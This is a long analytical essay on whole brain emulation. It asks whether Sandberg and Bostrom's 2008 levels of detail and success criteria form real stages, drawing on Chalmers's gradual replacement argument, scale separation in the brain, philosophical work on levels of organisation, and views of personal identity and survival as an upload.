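A reader who had studied with Mandelbaum objected in the comments that Hanson had ignored the overflow argument and was attacking a straw man. On this reading, the article says that a connectome-only upload would behave differently from the original, as the example of the sluggish copy shows, not that it would behave just like the original while lacking experience. The reader added that the argument probably fails anyway.

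Mandelbaum is discussing a copy of the brain's wiring, which would probably behave wrongly, whereas Hanson is discussing an emulation that already behaves correctly. The worry about motivation is much weaker for Hanson's emulation. If feelings help cause action, they do so through brain events that move muscles, and an emulation without those events would visibly fail criteria 4 and 5. If an emulation meets those criteria but lacks feelings, their absence hasn't changed what it does. Hanson is therefore right about work, but this doesn't help someone who hopes to survive as an upload.

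### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The best-known argument that an accurate emulation would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. His *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) defends a "principle of organizational invariance": any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same kind of experiences, whatever it is made of. A functional organisation consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and for how those states produce outputs.

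This is very close to the strict definition of emulation, which also requires the same inner rule. If Chalmers is right, a strict emulation at a fine enough grain would automatically have the kind of experience that criterion 6b requires.

The argument starts from the assumption that the principle is false, so that a silicon copy of Chalmers's brain, with the same organisation, has no experience. A series of cases connects the brain to the copy. The first has a chip in place of one neuron, and the chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The next has chips in place of two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain. The organisation is the same throughout, so the behaviour is too, yet experience has to disappear somewhere along the way.

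Experience might vanish all at once, so that replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules within a neuron, could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers thinks this very implausible, because nothing else in the basic laws of nature jumps in this way, and any point for the jump would be arbitrary.

Alternatively, experience might fade. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown, and he complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He is rational, conscious and free of any functional disorder, but wrong about nearly everything in his own experience. No known case is like this. The remaining possibility is that experience stays the same, which contradicts the assumption that the silicon copy has none. Chalmers presents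 this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) later applies the same reasoning to a brain whose processing moves gradually into a computer. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part of the brain does, including non-neural and subneural parts if they matter. Chalmers also predicts that few people would seriously doubt that friends and relatives with partly replaced brains were conscious after meeting them and seeing them behave normally.

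In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that the principle covers only what follows if a system has the right organisation. It would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have that organisation. Mogensen also offers a reply to the fading qualia argument. The reply assumes that conscious neural activity has a holistic structure, and Mogensen considers the need for this assumption its greatest weakness.

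Supporters of IIT could instead accept that chips wired together in place of the old neurons would be conscious, since the physical causal structure would survive. They could still deny that a program on one conventional computer would be conscious, since the same structure would exist there only as a description. But they would then have to accept that a person could lose consciousness during the transfer from chips to a program without showing any sign of it, which is the kind of case Chalmers finds hard to believe.

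If the gradual replacement argument works, researchers could look for the coarsest emulation that behaves correctly and expect it to be conscious as well. Chalmers defines the "fine enough grain" by behaviour, so the description must be detailed enough to determine what the system can do and would do in any situation. He thinks the neural level of the brain is likely to suffice and that a coarser one might. The argument would therefore give the scale one important boundary, which only experiments could locate, but it would not make level 7 more of a mind than level 6.

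A more radical proposal would make the level of mechanism almost irrelevant. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, suggests training neural networks to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour from recordings, without modelling how the brain produces them. In the 2008 terms, many of these "emulators" would be simulations. The recordings could come from single neurons or from coarse brain scans. Finer recordings should make the predictions more accurate, and a sufficiently accurate model might be conscious. Part of the evidence is that surgeons can produce emotions, images and even an urge to act by electrically stimulating a patient's brain. This shows that conscious states can have artificial causes, but not that they can occur without a brain, since every patient had a working one.

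### Was the scale ever meant to track minds?

A simple defence of the 2008 scales is that they were never meant to measure progress towards a mind. The workshop avoided theories of mind, and Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation up to and including 6a "does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions". They consider even physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, convenient but unnecessary, since some non-physicalist theories also allow an emulation to have mental properties. They do need assumptions about computing and the brain, for example that any uncomputable brain activity has no relevant effect on behaviour.

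This is a good defence of the levels of detail as a tool for estimating the resources emulation would need. It is less convincing as a defence of the scales as a whole, because the success criteria put "mind emulation" at 6b, just after individual emulation, as if it were the next thing to achieve. Sandberg and Bostrom also compare the search for the right level of detail with a question from philosophy and AI: "what level of organisation is necessary for intelligent, personal, or conscious behaviour?" This wording suggests that the same level is necessary for all three.

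Some readers have taken the scales this way. The philosopher Corry Shores, for example, describes a plan in which engineers copy the brain's cells, higher orders of organisation then arise spontaneously, and consciousness might finally emerge at the top. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores presents the success criteria as levels of attaining a "functionally isomorphic mind". Sandberg and Bostrom are more careful, since they leave open whether consciousness would follow. *Replication Ethics* (2017) states that even a working emulation of a human brain is not necessarily conscious unless one accepts functionalism, and that a conscious emulation is not necessarily the person whose brain it copies.

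Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. This would be true for beliefs and skills if they are defined by what they do. The evidence would be weaker for consciousness, because supporters of IIT also expect that a good enough simulation could behave like a person.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection hardly affects criteria 1 to 5. A parts list can be complete, and an emulated animal can learn normally, whichever theory of consciousness is true. The same goes for criterion 6a, because an employer or a friend can judge only what the emulation does. A false theory of mind might lead researchers to choose too coarse a model, but the mistake would show up in the emulation's behaviour.

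The objection is strongest at 6b. Suppose an emulation at level 5 already does a human job, and its builders add proteins to reach level 7. A workspace theorist would say it was conscious before the change. A subneural functionalist might think the change mattered, but only if the earlier model had left out something with a causal role. A supporter of IIT would see no improvement unless the builders also replaced the computer. The builders could not tell who was right by watching the emulation, because it might behave exactly as before.

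Criterion 6c, the survival of a particular person, depends even less on detail. Chalmers imagines a twin who is his molecule-for-molecule duplicate, with the same organisation and the same kind of experiences. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies, so the same organisation does not guarantee the same person. On some theories survival requires the original brain or body, while on others it requires the right continuity of memories and mental states, and Chalmers is unsure which is correct. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an exact material copy of a brain would appear to meet every criterion except possibly 6c.

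A theory of mind therefore does not explain why all eleven levels would be stages. At most it identifies one boundary, and the theories disagree about where that boundary is. For criteria 1 to 5, the explanation would have to come from a property of the brain itself, such as scale separation.

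## Does the brain have natural levels at which an emulation could stop?

An emulation could stop at a level of the brain below which finer detail made no difference to what the brain does. Such a level would exist if the brain had scale separation, meaning that someone could predict its large-scale behaviour without tracking its small-scale detail. Sandberg and Bostrom make scale separation a key assumption of WBE. If the assumption holds, at least one boundary on Fiala's list could reflect a fact about brains and not only modellers' convenience.

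### How scale separation works

Large-scale and small-scale processes can become independent when they differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time. In a laser, for example, huge numbers of atoms exchange energy with an oscillating electromagnetic field. Physicists can still describe the light as a set of patterns, called modes, and calculate how each mode grows or decays from large-scale quantities, without following the atoms.

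Computers also have scale separation, between electric currents and logic. In a digital circuit, any voltage above a threshold counts as a 1, so small variations in the current don't affect the calculation. This is why an emulator can ignore the currents.

Turbulent fluids have no such gap, because swirls of every size affect one another. Engineers can estimate the average drag on a wing without following every swirl, but they can't predict the exact flow that way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that large-scale prediction in such systems is impossible without simulating the entire small scale.

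A simple equation shows why the gap matters. Suppose a fast quantity *y* follows a slow quantity *x*:

τ d*y*/d*t* = *x* − *y*

Here τ (tau) is roughly the time *y* takes to respond. If *x* rises steadily through its whole range in a much longer time *T*, then *y* soon lags behind it by a fraction τ/*T* of that range. A modeller could delete the equation, set *y* equal to *x* and accept the error. If *y* responds in a millisecond, the error is 0.1% when *x* takes a second and 10% when *x* takes ten milliseconds. The error grows gradually as the two timescales get closer, so scale separation gives a clear boundary only where they are far apart.

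### Where the brain might have a cut-off

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest four places where the brain might have a cut-off. They don't match these to Fiala's levels, so the last column of the table is approximate.

| Possible cut-off | What a model could leave out | Nearest levels of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Minicolumns (small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex) | The activity of individual neurons | 3 or 4 |
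| Synapses | Most of the chemistry, with a simple rule in its place for how each synapse passes on signals and changes strength | 4 or 5 |
| Molecular concentrations | The movements of single molecules | 6 to 9 |
| Atoms | Everything smaller than an atom | 10 |

They consider the minicolumn cut-off perhaps less likely than the synaptic and molecular ones. A 2008 experiment they cite elsewhere is also some evidence against it, because stimulating a single neuron could influence a rat's decision about what it sensed. A model that tracked only groups of neurons would miss such effects, but one with a synaptic or molecular cut-off could capture them.

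Sandberg and Bostrom accept that WBE is infeasible if the brain has no cut-off. Processes at smaller scales would keep changing the brain's large-scale behaviour, so no simulation at a fixed scale could be an emulation. Researchers might still build useful models of particular parts of the brain.

A more practical danger is that the cut-off exists, but at a level too fine to simulate. They think a cut-off at the level of atoms is likely, but simulating every atom in a brain may never be feasible. They therefore list a separate assumption, that someone could build a computer that runs the model at the finest level it needs.

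They also give a stronger and a weaker version of scale separation. The stronger version, in one passage, is that a good enough scan and parts list at the cut-off would allow a project to meet the higher success criteria. The weaker version, in their list of assumptions, is that there may be several cut-offs, and each need only be sufficient for "one or more" of those criteria. The weaker version is easier to believe, because an emulation that behaves like a typical dog might need less detail than one that behaves like a particular dog.

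Some supporters of emulation think it hardly matters where the cut-off is. In the essay *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, Schulman (2009) reports the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that needing a finer level than expected might delay the project by only a decade or two. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged the philosopher John Searle, a critic of AI, to name any level, arguing that a computer could simulate it perfectly well. Schulman replies that the search for a cut-off might have to continue down to elementary particles, or to quantum processes that no step-by-step procedure describes. Kurzweil's answer may be reasonable if the cut-off is one or two levels lower than expected, but it assumes that there is a cut-off at a level practical to simulate.

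### What the workshop poll can show

The best-known expert opinion on where the cut-off lies comes from a poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop. Most participants favoured levels 4 to 6, and a few favoured lower or higher levels. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, two participants thought elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, but even they expected that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5.

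The participants also disagreed about which level would capture what makes one brain different from another. Fiala thought an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation. Others thought an emulation would need at least level 5 to capture individuality.

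Sandberg and Bostrom name thirteen participants, at least four of them philosophers or economists, and do not say how many answered. An informal poll can show which models a group of interested people thought worth trying in 2007, but not that the brain has a natural boundary at those levels, because the question was only how much resolution WBE would require. Someone who believed that accuracy improves smoothly with detail could still have answered "level 5" as a guess at where the model becomes good enough.

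The answers do not identify a single level either, since a level 4 model has no ion channels and a level 6 model includes the cell's metabolites. The group did agree on a single scanning resolution for emulation in this range, 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, so the differences between levels 4, 5 and 6 may matter more for building the model than for scanning the brain.

### The case for spikes

The spike is probably the most promising candidate for a natural level. A neuron either fires or doesn't, much as a bit is either 1 or 0. If a chemical change inside a cell never alters when the cell fires, it will never affect most other cells.

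In the interview with Muehlhauser, Koene gave several reasons to consider spikes important. Trains of spikes carry information from the eyes and ears, and patterns of spikes drive the muscles used in walking and speech. The relative timing of spikes on the two sides of a synapse determines whether the synapse strengthens, which is how the brain encodes long-term memories. Koene also cited practical evidence from Ted Berger's work on an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. According to Koene, this work had shown that reproducing the timing and patterns of spikes may often be adequate.

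Koene also argued that some features of the brain make it predictable. Neurons fire in bursts, rhythms coordinate their activity, and redundant groups of cells carry the same signal, so one region can communicate reliably with another. If this is right, these features help stop small disturbances from spreading, somewhat as voltage thresholds do in a computer. Koene's answer on whether scale separation holds was still only "Yes-ish".

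Not all neurons use spikes. Koene said that the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* communicate without them, although biologists have since found a few that do fire spikes. He also compared the worm's 302 neurons to 302 brain regions, because single cells do sophisticated jobs on their own. A cut-off at the level of spikes might therefore be natural for a mouse but wrong for a worm. Neuromodulators also complicate such a cut-off, because they can change how a whole circuit behaves without passing through its wiring.

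### Gradual error and slow molecules

Even in a brain that uses spikes, the exact boundary between level 4 and level 5 is hard to place. A level 4 model usually treats a neuron as one compartment and a level 5 model treats it as many, but a modeller can divide the same neuron into a thousand compartments, twenty, or one. Each time the modeller merges compartments, the model loses a little information about how signals combine along the dendrites, and there is no accepted point at which to stop merging.

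Nobody knows how much these small losses matter. A post for The New Atlantis criticised press coverage of a "cat-scale" brain simulation that IBM announced in 2009. The simulation omitted almost everything about neurons except their electrical signals, and its makers did not explain why the rest was irrelevant. According to the post, small errors might disappear as noise, or they might build up until the whole system behaved very differently.

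Schulman considers a copy of a computer's processor that gets 99.9% of its operations right. It would make a million mistakes in every billion instructions, and most programs would crash. Brains tolerate much more error, because their parts are already noisy and an error smaller than the noise should usually do little harm. The exception is an error that always goes in the same direction. If every synapse in a model strengthened slightly too easily, the emulation might behave well for an hour but badly after a year of learning.

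Slow molecular processes cause a different problem. In brains, size and speed often don't go together, but Sandberg and Bostrom pair them when they describe scale separation as the independence of "larger/slower" processes from "smaller/faster" ones. Lasting changes in synapses take minutes to hours, yet they depend on molecules far smaller than neurons, whose spikes last about a millisecond. In the equation above, these molecules would be *x*, not *y*. A modeller can't average them away as fast fluctuations, because the faster activity depends on them.

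How much this matters depends on the success criterion. A modeller could treat the slow quantities as fixed when simulating one second of waking activity, which might be enough for criterion 3. Criterion 4 requires the capacity to learn, so the model must change the slow quantities correctly over much longer periods.

That does not have to mean simulating every molecule. Synapses also adapt temporarily to repeated use, and modellers can usually represent this with one to three extra variables per synapse. Lasting changes that involve proteins might have similar summaries, but no one has found them all. If they exist, the best model might combine neurons from level 4 with a few quantities from level 7, so it would not fit on any one level.

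### Different detail in different places

Such a mixture would agree with Koene's hunch that one emulation will combine several levels of detail. He told Muehlhauser, for example, that a model might have to distinguish types of receptor at some synapses, because these affect how particular neurons can communicate. The hunch also fits how engineers already emulate computers. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulator can take a shortcut through a mathematical calculation, because only the answer matters, but may still need to simulate the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect.

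Koene also distinguished the detail in the finished model from the detail researchers must study to build it. He thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein in a whole brain. But he thought researchers would very probably study proteins thoroughly in representative samples, to learn how their measurements relate to the numbers in the model. A level 4 emulation might therefore depend on a great deal of level 7 research.

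His method is to draw a box around part of the brain, choose which incoming and outgoing signals are of interest, and work out the function that connects them. The boxes can differ in size. Each may have a level beyond which extra detail is useless, but that level may vary from box to box. In that case scale separation would hold, but there would still be no single level of detail that the whole brain needs.

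### Computers have layers by design

Schulman argues that we can explain a computer one layer at a time only because engineers designed it in layers. A web browser runs on instructions, which run on a processor, which runs on electric currents, and someone can explain everything in one layer without mentioning the others. People who expect one clean level at which a brain emulation could stop often have computers in mind, but nobody designed the brain, and its supposed layers are a way for people to understand it.

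Schulman's evidence is that causes in the brain run in both directions, since chemical imbalances can cause mental disorders and changes in the mind also change the brain. He concludes that the mind is a "tangled hierarchy" and that a successful copy would have to include every level that affects the mind and is affected by it. Neurons also have no designer who could supply their specification, so researchers can only infer it from observation and can never be completely sure they have it right.

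Scale separation occurs in nature as well as in machines. The air in a room has a pressure and a temperature, and meteorologists can forecast the weather without tracking individual molecules. So it does little to support Schulman that Sandberg and Bostrom's two examples of scale separation, the laser and the computer, are machines while turbulence occurs in nature.

Evolution might also favour separate layers. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Potochnik describes the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon's view that complex organisms could evolve only if they were built from fairly independent modules. Potochnik is unconvinced, because outside influences so often shape what happens inside supposedly independent parts. General arguments can't settle whether the brain has clean layers, but the comparison with computers does show that researchers need to look for them rather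 than assume they exist.

### Philosophers on levels of organisation

Doubts about natural levels apply to biology in general, not only to brains. Biology textbooks often begin with levels that range from molecules and cells up to organisms and ecosystems, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology*, no general definition of these levels is widely accepted. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed the classic version in 1958. It has six levels, from elementary particles to social groups, and everything on one level is made of things from the level below.

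Potochnik and McGill (2012) argue in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* that nature doesn't divide neatly into levels. Tissues, for example, consist of both cells and the large molecules that hold the cells together. Causes also cross levels. One animal can affect another by releasing a pheromone, which is a molecule, or by eating it.

Potochnik and McGill propose replacing levels with scale, which is continuous. The dominant causes can still change from one scale to another. For example, when two species of birds compete for nesting sites, more of one species means fewer of the other within an area about 10 metres across. Over 10 kilometres the pattern reverses, because both species prefer coniferous forest. Potochnik and McGill call such divisions "quasi levels". These reflect real causal differences, but where to draw them depends on the question, so a biologist studying how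 far the birds migrate might need different ones.

In *Levels of Organization* (2015), the philosopher Markus Eronen raises a problem for the theory that a mechanism is at one level and its working parts are at the next level down. In the retina, rods and cones are both parts of the mechanism that turns light into electrical signals, and both contain the same kind of sodium channel. If only direct parts of the same thing can share a level, a channel in a rod is not at the same level as an identical channel in a cone. If parts of parts also count, the rod's channel is at the same level as a whole cone. Eronen concludes that scientists can manage with two simpler ideas, what something is made of and how large or fast it is. He considers dividing a scale into the sizes of atoms, molecules and cells "merely heuristic", a helpful convention.

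The philosopher Carl Craver, whose theory was one of Eronen's targets, defends levels. In *Levels*, he writes that giving up the idea altogether is about as realistic as giving up metaphors of weight. *Defending Levels*, an abstract for a 2022 conference, calls the attempt to eliminate levels an over-reaction to a real problem.

But the levels Craver defends are local to each mechanism. A working part is at a lower level than the thing it belongs to, and the theory has no general rule for when two things are at the same level. Craver explicitly rejects a single set of layers for all of nature. In *Mechanisms and Emergence*, Craver (2015) also accepts that people can draw a mechanism's boundaries in several equally correct ways.

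So the dispute matters less for emulation than it first appears. Craver's levels would support analyzing each mechanism in the brain separately, much like Koene's boxes, but not a single numbered layer across the whole brain. The philosopher William Wimsatt offers more hope of a general level. He suggests that things behave most regularly and predictably at certain sizes, and that levels are the peaks on a graph of regularity against size. Such a peak would be a good place for an emulation to stop. But Wimsatt guessed that the peaks are sharp for atoms and become lower and broader as things get larger, and that neat levels break down in many parts of biology.

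These arguments are mostly about how nature is organized, while Fiala's list is about how much a model includes. Potochnik warns against confusing the two, and also argues that a description can be made more detailed in many ways, so there is no single scale from abstract to detailed. The same is true of Fiala's list. A modeller could add the cell's inner geometry (level 9) and leave out gene activity (level 7). The list puts proteins before geometry, but nothing about brains requires a model to add them in that order.

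### What a cut-off would mean for the scale

If researchers found a wide cut-off at the synapse, models coarser than this would fail to learn as the animal does, and models at least this detailed would succeed. Adding metabolites, proteins and single molecules would require more computation without improving the behaviour. Only one of the ten boundaries between the eleven levels would mark a real difference, and scale separation would explain why. There might be a few such boundaries if learning, individual character or different parts of the brain needed different cut-offs, but the case for scale separation gives no reason to expect ten.

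Even a real cut-off would not be a stage, because it would only determine how much detail a finished emulation needs. The builders would not have to make a series of coarser models first. They could begin with a model finer than the cut-off and simplify it later, as some people at the Oxford workshop expected.

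## Would a project have to meet the levels in order?

A project would have to meet the first few success criteria in order, mainly because of how Sandberg and Bostrom define them. After criterion 3, the order depends on the project's approach, and it could meet several criteria at once. The levels of detail have no required order, and a project might well go through them in reverse.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not compare the criteria pair by pair, so most of the dependencies below criterion 6 are inferred from the wording of their table.

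### From the parts list to typical behaviour

Criteria 1a and 1b can be met in either order. Researchers can compile a parts list from samples of many brains without scanning any one brain completely. They can also scan a whole brain before they know what everything in the images does.

Criterion 2 requires both a scan and a parts list, because a brain database by definition combines the two. Criterion 3 requires criterion 2, because the table defines a functional emulation as one that simulates the objects in a brain database. Brainerd called this kind of order a measurement sequence. Nobody could find a project that reached criterion 2 without a scan, because whatever it had built would not count as a brain database.

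The work itself is less orderly. Sandberg and Bostrom found few clear cases in which one capability must be complete before work on another can begin. Developing software to interpret scans, for example, requires some images, but not a scan of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers run a model, see where it differs from the animal, and go back to measure whatever seems to be missing. A project could therefore reach criterion 3 with a crude database and then return to criterion 1 for a better scan.

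Criterion 4 includes the activity that criterion 3 requires, because an animal's full range of behaviour includes sleeping and waking.

### Individuals and jobs

Criterion 5 is the first that does not, by definition, require meeting the one before it. An emulation could resemble one individual without having the full range of abilities typical of its species, because using old memories and skills does not require the ability to form new ones. If a project copied a pianist's brain but got the rules for lasting changes in synapses wrong, the emulation might play the pianist's repertoire, recognise old friends and tell the same jokes, but forget each conversation soon after it ended. It would have most of the original's memories and skills, as criterion 5 requires, but fail criterion 4, which requires a normal capacity to learn.

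This combination is believable because people with severe amnesia can remain recognisably themselves without forming new memories. It also fits Fiala's view that capturing an individual might take less detail than capturing everything the brain's chemistry contributes. However, criterion 5 also requires correct responses, which could include learning. Criterion 5 would then require criterion 4, but again only by definition.

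The reverse is easier to picture. A model built from data on hundreds of dogs might bark, fetch and learn as dogs do without being a copy of any particular dog. The original connectome of the worm *C. elegans* combined data from several worms, so a model that relied on it might behave like a typical worm but could not be a copy of any individual worm.

Criterion 6a, filling a social role, does not require 4 or 5. An emulation could keep a company's accounts without being a copy of anyone, and without being able to swim, grieve or learn a language. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that a low-fidelity copy might be humanlike without being a specific human, or might do some human tasks and be alien in other ways.

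A good copy of an individual could also fail to fill a role. Some of the learning that controls movement takes place in the spinal cord. If a project scanned only the brain and attached a generic spinal cord, Sandberg and Bostrom think the emulation might need months of subjective time to adapt, with its simulated body essentially paralysed. They note that people with spinal injuries do not lose their identity, but the emulation would be much less useful. Early emulations may also run more slowly than brains, and a perfect copy of a nurse could not work on a ward if it needed an hour to do one second of thinking.

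A social role also depends on other people's acceptance, so a new law could allow an emulation to meet criterion 6a without any change to the emulation.

An emulation could meet criterion 6b, conscious experience, at almost any point in the order. If consciousness needs only the kind of activity found in an awake brain, an emulation might have experiences as soon as it met criterion 3. If integrated information theory is right, an emulation on a conventional computer could meet every criterion up to 6a and never meet 6b.

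### Survival

Whether an emulation meets criterion 6c, the survival of a particular person, depends on which view of personal identity is correct. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains in the hope of future revival. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards saying that a full emulation "done optimally" would be revival, and five (23%) at least leaned towards saying it would not. The group was small and probably unusually optimistic, but they were all asked about an optimal emulation, so their disagreement was probably mostly about identity.

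Philosophers disagree as well. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% said that someone who enters a teletransporter dies, and 35.2% said that the person survives. (A teletransporter destroys a body and builds an exact copy out of new matter.) In an earlier survey that Chalmers reports, answers varied widely with philosophers' views of identity. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67% leaned towards survival and 22% towards death. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12% leaned towards survival and 70% towards death.

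Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Under these theories, an emulation may be the original person if the scan destroys the brain, but it is only a copy if the brain survives, because the living human is the closer continuer. Two projects could therefore produce identical emulations, and only one would meet criterion 6c.

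Asking the emulation would not settle the matter. One survey respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about this kind of survival would still be enthusiastic. An emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to learn what had happened.

Shores also worries that, because brains contain a lot of randomness, a copy with its own randomness might drift from the original until it was a different person. But an emulation only has to behave as the original might have behaved. Drift is a problem for 6c only if a person could not survive it, and people change a good deal over a lifetime without becoming someone else.

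### Several criteria at once

Sandberg and Bostrom write that meeting criterion 3 at a fine enough resolution would imply meeting some or all of the others, "assuming some supervenience thesis". One set of properties supervenes on another if any two things that match in the second must also match in the first. For example, two prints with the same coloured dots in the same places must show the same picture, so what a print shows supervenes on its dots.

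Suppose that behaviour, memory and learning are fully determined by what neurons and synapses do. An emulation that reproduced all of this activity for one brain would behave, remember and learn as that brain would. It would therefore meet criteria 3, 4 and 5 together, on its first fully accurate run, and its builders would not create a typical dog first and add a particular dog's memories later.

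The argument needs the thesis that the mind supervenes on the brain's causal organisation, which a computer might share. This is stronger than the familiar thesis that two physically identical people would have identical minds, which does not apply to an emulation because an emulation is not physically identical to a brain. The stronger thesis is fairly safe for behaviour and learning, as long as a computer can carry out the processes involved. For consciousness, Chalmers defends it and supporters of integrated information theory deny it. It fails for criterion 6c, as Chalmers's example of the molecule-for-molecule twin shows.

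Even if an emulation met all the criteria at once, it might appear to meet them in order, because some take longer to test. Researchers could recognise waking activity in an emulated dog within seconds, and the owner might recognise the dog within an hour, but checking that it learned normally could take a year.

The field as a whole could also make a sudden jump, depending on which technology matures last. If computing power matures last, Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of increasingly complex animals to appear as computers improve. If scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling matures last, enough computing power may already be available, and researchers could move rapidly from simple animals to humans. The timing of these separate technologies would then cause a jump that looks like the start of a new stage.

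### Would the higher levels emerge?

Shores doubts that a low-level copy would be enough to meet the higher criteria. Shores compares WBE to emulating a swarm of gnats. A programmer who doesn't understand the swarm can model how one gnat responds to others, run thousands of copies, and expect the swarm's movement to emerge.

The neurologist Todd Feinberg raises the objection in *Why the mind is not a radically emergent feature of the brain* (2001), which distinguishes two kinds of hierarchy. An army is a non-nested hierarchy, in which a general commands the troops and is separate from them. A body is a nested hierarchy, in which organs consist of tissues and tissues consist of cells. Feinberg argues that the brain produces a nested hierarchy, and that this hierarchy has no top at which consciousness could appear.

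Feinberg's main example, quoted at length by Shores (2009) in *Feinberg, Why the Mind is Not a Radically Emergent Feature*, is vision. Cells early in the visual system respond to small areas of the scene, so their activity indicates where a line is but not that the line belongs to a face. Cells further along respond to a face almost anywhere in view, so their activity doesn't indicate where the face is. People see the face and the location of its lines at once, so Feinberg concludes that both groups of cells contribute to the experience.

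Shores infers that if Feinberg is right, engineers cannot emulate only the lower levels and expect the rest to emerge. They would need to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. But Shores is not fully convinced by Feinberg, and suggests that someone who looked only at a magnet's iron atoms might never notice its magnetic field.

The natural reply is that a complete low-level copy already contains every interaction. If face cells influence line cells, they do it through axons, synapses and chemicals, which the copy includes. In a similar example from Sandberg and Bostrom, if the brain binds ideas together using coordinated rhythms that emerge from the properties of neurons, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce those rhythms whether or not anyone understands them. Feinberg's hierarchy also differs from both 2008 scales. In a spiking model, line cells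 and face cells are all at level 4, and a model without the face cells would just be missing part of the brain.

The reply would fail if the whole brain had powers that its parts and their interactions did not determine. Philosophers call this strong or radical emergence. Feinberg argues against this view, which he attributes to the neuroscientist Roger Sperry. Sperry thought that conscious properties control the flow of nerve impulses. If Sperry was right, a program that followed only the rules for neurons might get the impulses wrong.

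In the later *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2020) argue that consciousness is an ordinary case of emergence and that the properties and interactions of the parts can explain it, even though influence runs both up and down the hierarchy. This supports the reply to Shores more than it supports Shores's conclusion.

Feinberg and Mallatt also describe three levels that evolved in sequence: life, nervous systems, and the special features of conscious brains, such as image-forming eyes and mapped mental images. Each keeps the features of the level below, so these levels come closer to real stages than the levels of detail do. But evolution had to build each on the one before, whereas a scan would copy a finished brain. (Their theory may still count against criterion 6b, because it traces consciousness to the life of an organism.)

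Shores is right that emulation needs some high-level understanding, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept this. The need is greatest for partial emulations. A copy of the visual cortex alone would lack the signals that the rest of the brain sends back to it, so its builders would have to understand those signals well enough to supply them.

### From finer models to coarser ones

A project that began with a very detailed model and simplified it later would go through the levels of detail in reverse. Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers will not yet have the experience or test systems to know which elements are necessary.

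A modeller can safely leave out an element only if they know it makes no difference. The most direct way to find out is to remove that element alone from a working model and see whether the behaviour changes. When a coarse model fails, researchers don't necessarily learn why.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy for small animals. Researchers would collect data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, then use it to find out which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The results would guide work on mammals, where Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of single neurons to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

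A team might start with a mouse model at level 7, which includes proteins, and discover that a few extra numbers for each synapse can replace nearly all the proteins. It would end up with a slightly enlarged level 4 model that runs much faster and behaves just as well. The team would have made progress even though the level number fell.

Other considerations favor starting with less detail. Finer models take more computing power, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that detailed models often have many free parameters, which are numbers that researchers have to set. If researchers guess these numbers poorly, a detailed model may be less accurate than a simple one. A team that lacks data or computing power might therefore begin with a coarse model and add detail where it fails. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that if nobody finds the right level early, researchers will have to work on several levels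 at once.

### Three routes to an emulation

The order of the success criteria also changes with the method. The table compares three imaginary projects, leaving out consciousness and survival.

| Route | Probable order | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and copy one brain | 1a and 1b, then 2, then 3, then 4, 5 and 6a in any order or together | Nothing |
| Build a generic model from pooled data | 1a, then the activity described in 3, the behaviour described in 4, and perhaps 6a | 1b, 2 and 5 |
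| Replace a living brain piece by piece | Local versions of 1a, 1b and 2 for each piece, then 3, 4, 5 and 6a together at the end | A complete scan made before the emulation |

The scan-and-copy project follows the 2008 table most closely. The team preserves one brain, scans it, adds a parts list and runs the model, which at first may show little more than the rhythms of sleep. The later steps are less certain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expects the technology to produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it can preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality. Such a mind might be able to do some jobs before it met criterion 4 or 5.

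The second team combines measurements from many animals and never scans a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list a similar model as a milestone called "organism simulation". They say it would not be a true emulation, because it would represent the species and not an individual. Apparently even a "species generic" emulation has to start from one particular brain. The pooled model could still do everything that criterion 4 describes, but it could not meet criterion 5 until someone added data from an individual.

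Real projects would probably mix these two methods. Zanichelli and colleagues report that data sets recording both brain structure and brain activity in the same individual are exceptionally rare. A team that had scanned one brain would therefore have to estimate many of that brain's parameters from other brains.

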